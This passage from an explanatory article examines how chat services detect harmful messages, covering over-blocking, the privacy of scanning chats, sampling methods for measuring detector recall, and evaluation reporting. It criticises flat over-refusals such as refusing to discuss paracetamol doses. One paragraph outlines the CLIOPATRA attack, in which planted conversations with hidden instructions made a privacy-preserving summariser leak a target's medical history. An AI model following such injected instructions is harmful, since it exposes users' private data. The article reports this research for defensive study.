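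Some over-blocking comes from the policy, so a better detector won't remove it. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new limits on details of past mass attacks apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. They will therefore affect historians, journalists and people who design school security. ChatGPT will also withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers who show no sign of violent intent. Because OpenAI has to predict who is under 18, ChatGPT will withhold the same information from some adults.

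In 2025, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and then reduced the limit to zero by 25 November, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*. This rule needs no toxicity detector and can't miss a harmful chat with anyone it excludes, but it also ends their harmless chats, including any that helped them.

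Over-blocking can also make people less safe. Somebody who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous may be planning an overdose, or may have a toddler who has just swallowed some. A flat refusal helps neither of them. A reply that gives the number of a poison line and asks what has happened would help both, so a flag on a subject like this should usually change the reply instead of blocking it.

### Should companies scan private chats?

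People tell chatbots things that they wouldn't tell a friend. The objection to scanning is that it treats every user as a suspect to find a few dangerous ones. Users who expect surveillance may avoid asking about abuse, addiction or suicidal thoughts, even when a good answer would help them. False flags can also expose intimate conversations to moderators, who would read about 10,000 harmless messages a day at the medium threshold in the worked example.

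A flag on one company's service may also affect a user elsewhere. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. This makes it harder for an offender banned from one service to move to another, but a wrong flag could also lead other services to act against an innocent person.

One argument for scanning chats is that the company's model writes half of every conversation, so the company has more responsibility for the content than a letter carrier has for a letter. The company's computers must also process each message to answer it. On a discussion site, other readers can report a threat, but a private chat has no other readers, and the BlenderBot 3 results showed that users rarely use a reporting button even when they have one. Without scanning, a company would probably never learn that its chatbot was helping somebody plan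 an attack or groom a child.

Both arguments are easier to judge if we separate automatic scanning from what follows it. If a classifier only changes the chatbot's next answer, no person learns anything new. Users lose more privacy when an employee reads the chat, and more still when the company contacts a parent or the police. One can therefore accept automatic checks on every message and still consistently demand strong evidence before anybody reads one. OpenAI's rules partly follow this pattern. The company reserves its deeper review for a limited subset of cases, and parents who receive alerts can't read their children's chats.

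How strong the evidence must be depends partly on results that companies have not published. OpenAI plans to begin publishing a Community Safety Report in 2027. Readers will learn little from the total number of police referrals about whether the intrusion is worthwhile unless the company also reports how many conversations its staff read, what share turned out to be harmless, and what the police found when they followed up.

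## How can a service measure a detector on its own traffic?

Precision is easy to measure. Moderators label a random sample of the messages the detector flagged and count how many are harmful. The service can also use this sample to estimate the false-positive rate, because it knows how many messages it handled and nearly all of them were harmless. At the imaginary service with ten million messages a day, the detector flags 17,990 at the medium threshold. If 44.5% of the sampled messages are harmful, about 9,990 of the flagged messages are false alarms, or 0.1% of all harmless messages.

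Recall is much harder to measure, because checking flagged messages doesn't reveal what the detector missed. On the imaginary service, 2,000 harmful messages a day go unflagged among almost ten million harmless ones, or about one in 5,000. Moderators who labelled 10,000 random unflagged messages would find two misses on average, but they could easily find none or four. Their estimate of recall would then be 100% or 67%, when the true figure is 80%.

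Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, set the goal of estimating the rate of misses to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. If p is the share of unflagged messages that are harmful, the usual formula for a random sample gives

n ≈ (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p ≈ 96 / p

So the sample has to be large enough to contain about 96 misses, however rare they are. If one item in 5,000 is a miss, that requires 480,000 labels, which would take one moderator about 2,700 days. The resulting estimate would put recall between roughly 77% and 83%.

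The main ways of choosing messages to label differ in what they can estimate.

| Messages that people label | What the labels can estimate |
|---|---|
| Random sample of flagged messages | Precision and, with the traffic total, the false-positive rate |
| Random sample of all messages | Prevalence, precision, false-positive rate and recall, but recall only roughly when harm is rare |
| Sample by score band, with reweighting | The same quantities, usually with fewer labels |
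| Collection of hard cases | Progress on known weaknesses, but no rate for ordinary traffic |

### Sampling by score band

A service can measure its detector with fewer labels by labelling more messages where misses are likely. Wei and colleagues tested this on Civil Comments with a deliberately crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. The filter found only 33% of the toxic comments. To estimate that figure with fewer labels, they trained a separate classifier to score the comments that had passed the filter, then sorted those comments into bands by score. They labelled a few comments from each band and used those labels to decide how many more each band needed. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

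The next table applies the idea to the imaginary service's unflagged messages, with 10,000 labels in total. In the table's invented score bands, three quarters of the toxic messages the detector missed score just below the threshold.

| Score band | Unflagged messages | Misses | Messages labelled | Misses found (average) | Messages each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 30 | 50 |
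| Middle | 900,000 | 400 | 3,000 | 1.3 | 300 |
| Low | 8,982,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.06 | 1,800 |

Reweighting means multiplying each miss by the number in the last column, so that each band counts in proportion to its real size. Without reweighting, the near-threshold band would make misses look far more common than they are. The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error is about 600 misses, compared with 1,400 for a random sample of 10,000.

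The estimate is least reliable in the low band. Most samples would find no misses there, but about one in eighteen would find at least one, and a single miss would add 1,800 to the estimate, nearly doubling it. A real detector may also have many more low-scoring misses than the one in this example. In ToxicChat, OpenAI's API gave most toxic prompts low scores, so an operator who used the same API to choose the bands would save little. Scores from a different model would help more, since that model may detect harm that the detector misses. Poor scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

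Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used a continuous version of this method every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that gives each item its own chance of selection, based on its number of views and a risk score. A private chat message has only one reader, so a chat service could leave out the views and use the weight

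w = s^γ + ε

where s is the risk score, γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky messages, and ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring messages some chance of selection. If pᵢ is the chance of drawing message i, and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one, then

prevalence ≈ Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

A message that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. To get recall, the operator divides the weighted count of harmful messages the detector flagged by the weighted count of all harmful messages. The same sample can also give separate figures for each language or country, although the rarer groups will have few examples.

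### Using a model to label the sample

Pinterest labels items with a language model that reads each one along with the policy. According to Dobi and colleagues, this is about 15 times as fast as human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Before using the model for a new policy, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people.

Because harm is rare, even a low rate of false alarms from the labelling model can ruin the measurement. Suppose the model recognises 90% of harmful messages and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful. It would identify 1,800 of the imaginary detector's 2,000 daily misses, but it would also count nearly 10,000 harmless messages as misses. The detector's recall would appear to be about 38% when it is really 80%.

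Statisticians have a correction for prevalence. If r is the labelling model's recall and f its false-positive rate,

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

In this example the measured prevalence is 0.19%, and the formula corrects it to 0.1%. But if the operator mistakenly took f to be 0.15%, the corrected prevalence would be about 0.04%. Measuring f to within 20% from a random sample of harmless messages would take about 96,000 human labels, which defeats the purpose of using a model.

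It takes less work to have people check every message the model marks as harmful, which would be about 19 in a random sample of 10,000. This check removes the false misses but leaves any harm the model failed to recognise, so people should also label some of the messages it passed. Dobi and colleagues recommend drawing these checks from the same weighted sample, because a convenient set of examples may be easier or harder to label than the traffic.

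### Checking what the first stage rejected

*sharetrawl* used a stronger language model to check a cheaper, weaker one. The cheaper model scored 243,997 published conversations, and those with a score of at least 5 went to the stronger model, which flagged 14,998 of them. To find out what the cheaper model had missed, *sharetrawl* also ran the stronger model on 2,000 of the 151,783 conversations that the cheaper one had rejected, and it flagged one.

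One in 2,000 is 0.05%, which scales up to about 76 misses. The cheap model's recall is therefore

14,998 / (14,998 + 76) = 99.5%

An estimate based on one miss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to 0.28%, which would mean as many as 429 misses and a recall as low as 97.2%.

Recall was high in large part because the cheaper model had a low threshold for passing conversations to the stronger one. It passed on 38% of all conversations, and the stronger model flagged only about one in six of those.

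The same check would be much less informative for the imaginary service. With one miss per 5,000 unflagged messages, two out of three samples of 2,000 would contain no misses. Finding none would rule out a miss rate above about 0.15%, but that rate would still mean 15,000 misses a day and a recall of only 35%. The check worked for sharetrawl because harm under its broad policy was common and the first stage let so much of it through.

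The 99.5% also measures recall against the stronger model, not against human judgement. If both models miss the same kind of harm, the check counts it as a correct rejection. If people found harm in 1% of the rejected conversations and otherwise agreed with the stronger model, there would be about 1,500 misses and recall would fall to 91%. Having people read a sample of a few hundred rejected conversations would be enough to detect a problem of that size.

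### Collections of hard cases

Researchers often build tests from messages that an existing system handles badly. LMSYS-Chat-1M uses a test of 110 toxic messages from its logs that an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation API had missed. The earlier API's recall on those messages is therefore zero, whether it had caught 10% or 99% of the toxic messages in the logs.

A new detector's score on such a set is also hard to interpret. Suppose the old detector caught 90% of toxic traffic and the new one catches half of the rest. The new detector's score on the hard cases would be the same whether it also catches everything the old one did, for a recall of 95% on the traffic, or only 60% of that, for a recall of 59%.

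Selecting the highest scores creates the opposite bias. For one test in the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a safety report on an older model, OpenAI used its moderation API to score the last user message in WildChat conversations, then took the 200 highest-scoring conversations in each harm category. This set is useful for OpenAI's purpose, which was to test how a chatbot responds to openly harmful requests. It would be nearly worthless for testing the API, because it excludes the harmful messages that the API scored too low.

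OpenAI's more recent system cards use test sets called Production Benchmarks, which score the chatbot's own answers with the surrounding safeguards turned off, so they don't measure a detector. OpenAI introduced them after its models came close to perfect scores on an older test. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The GPT-5 card described the conversations less clearly, as "representative of production data", which a reader could easily take to mean ordinary traffic.

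To estimate rates, OpenAI uses a different sample. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes drawing ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random, having the new model write a new last reply, and grading the result automatically. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. A uniform sample can support such an estimate, though OpenAI cautions that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare harms.

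*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared the two approaches on earlier OpenAI models. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the hard cases did so in seven, which is about chance. The test was small and concerned chatbots' answers, but detectors have the same problem, because a new version can improve on the collected failures while getting worse on other messages.

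An operator can still rerun hard cases after every update to check that old failures haven't returned, without waiting for another 96 misses to turn up in a random sample.

### When staff can't read the messages

All of these methods require a person or a model to read messages, which users and contracts often restrict. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic. If people who ask for harmful things prefer temporary chats, the measured prevalence will be too low, and sampling more of the remaining traffic won't correct it.

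Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets staff study groups of conversations. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details, and the system clusters similar descriptions. It then discards small clusters, summarises the others and checks the summaries for private information.

In *Clio* (2024), researchers tested Anthropic's safety classifiers on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. A model rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. For each cluster of conversations, the researchers compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The researchers then looked for errors in clusters where the two measures disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, apparently because CVs contain so much personal information, and discussions of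 the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

This comparison is a good way to discover what kind of mistake a detector makes, but it doesn't measure recall. The classifiers flagged 31% of the conversations in a cluster about unrestricted role play on sensitive themes, but some of the other 69% may have broken no rule. The comparison also assumes that the rating model is correct. And because a cluster needs many similar conversations, Clio can't find an isolated extreme case or prove that some kind of misuse is absent.

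For safety work, Anthropic turns off some of the privacy protections that Clio applies to published summaries. It keeps small clusters, skips the privacy check on the summaries, and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts.

Even the full protections can fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations that resembled a target's medical chat and contained hidden instructions to reveal its details. They added one fewer conversation than the minimum cluster size, so Clio kept the cluster only if the target's chat joined it. Knowing the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The target chats were synthetic. An outside team hired by Anthropic could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues respond that the team didn't consider attackers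 who can insert conversations.

Google's Urania offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result:

Pr[result with the conversation] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Urania adds random noise when it forms clusters, measures their size and counts their keywords. A language model then summarizes each cluster from its keywords alone. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) later used Urania to study image-generation chats that the researchers could not view individually. Urania can show an operator that a detector struggles with a common subject, but it is the wrong tool for counting rare misses because it hides every individual conversation, including one in which somebody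 plans an attack.

If nobody is allowed to read a service's traffic, the operator can try to predict the detector's errors. Faulkner and colleagues gave a language model a message and a guard model's decision, and asked whether the decision was right. They supplied examples from other datasets, as an operator would have to if it couldn't read its own service's messages. Granite Guardian's decisions were right 58% of the time on average across 13 datasets, and the best version of this method judged 84% of the guard's decisions correctly. For Qwen3Guard, the best version judged 79% correctly, compared with 68% for trusting every decision, but it beat that baseline on only six of the 13 datasets.

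The researchers replaced each message with a noisy code that conceals its wording, to simulate a service where models can't read the messages either. The gain over trusting every decision then ranged from slightly below zero to three percentage points. An operator under such strict rules has little choice but to ask some users for permission to label their messages, and those who volunteer may differ from other users.

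### Old and synthetic traffic

A labelled sample also goes out of date. Public chat datasets lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months, according to the sharetrawl page, and researchers often use them for years. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how much this matters. They had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rate of each kind of bad reply with its rate on ChatGPT.

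WildChat was still informative two to three years after it was collected. Williams and colleagues found that its estimates for three GPT-5 models were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The errors were far larger for failures involving tools and long tasks, which were rare in 2023. An operator could therefore use an old dataset to roughly estimate familiar harms, but not harms that depend on features the chatbot didn't have when the data was collected.

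Even a large sample can miss rare problems. Sheahan and Carroll note that a problem has to occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. One appearance shows that the problem exists, but measuring a detector's recall on it requires many more.

Recent traffic changes too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad replies often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. A detector's recall measured one week may not hold a few months later, so a small sample every week is more useful than a large one every year.

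Keeping real prompts and generating new replies also produces synthetic data. This method suits a detector that checks replies, because the operator can test the detector on a new chatbot's style before release. The prompts keep their typos, odd requests and real mix of subjects. But the method changes only the last reply in a conversation, so it can't reproduce how users would have reacted to the new one.

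Fully synthetic conversations are much easier to tell from real ones than conversations with regenerated replies are. Williams and colleagues had a model judge whether conversations came from a test. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in each conventional test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those with regenerated replies. An operator could run the same check on synthetic messages before using them to test a detector. If a model can easily pick them out, the detector may also be responding to their style. Passing the check would not make the proportion of harmful messages realistic, so the operator would still have to take prevalence from real traffic.

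### What an evaluation report should state

The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. It doesn't define accuracy, and the literal measure can be very flattering. Wei and colleagues' keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate while missing two thirds of the toxic comments. A useful report on a chat service's detector would state:

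- The source and dates of the traffic, how the operator sampled it, and which users or kinds of chat the sample leaves out.
- The policy, including decisions on borderline cases, and whether people or a model applied it. If a model did, the report should give its error rates against human labels.
- The prevalence of harm, with a confidence interval and the unit: messages, conversations or users.
- The threshold, and the calibration data behind it.
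- The false-positive rate as a share of harmless traffic, with separate figures for the main languages and subjects.
- Recall for each type of harm, with the number of harmful examples behind each figure. If a category has only a handful, the operator should collect examples for longer or combine it with a related category, and say so.
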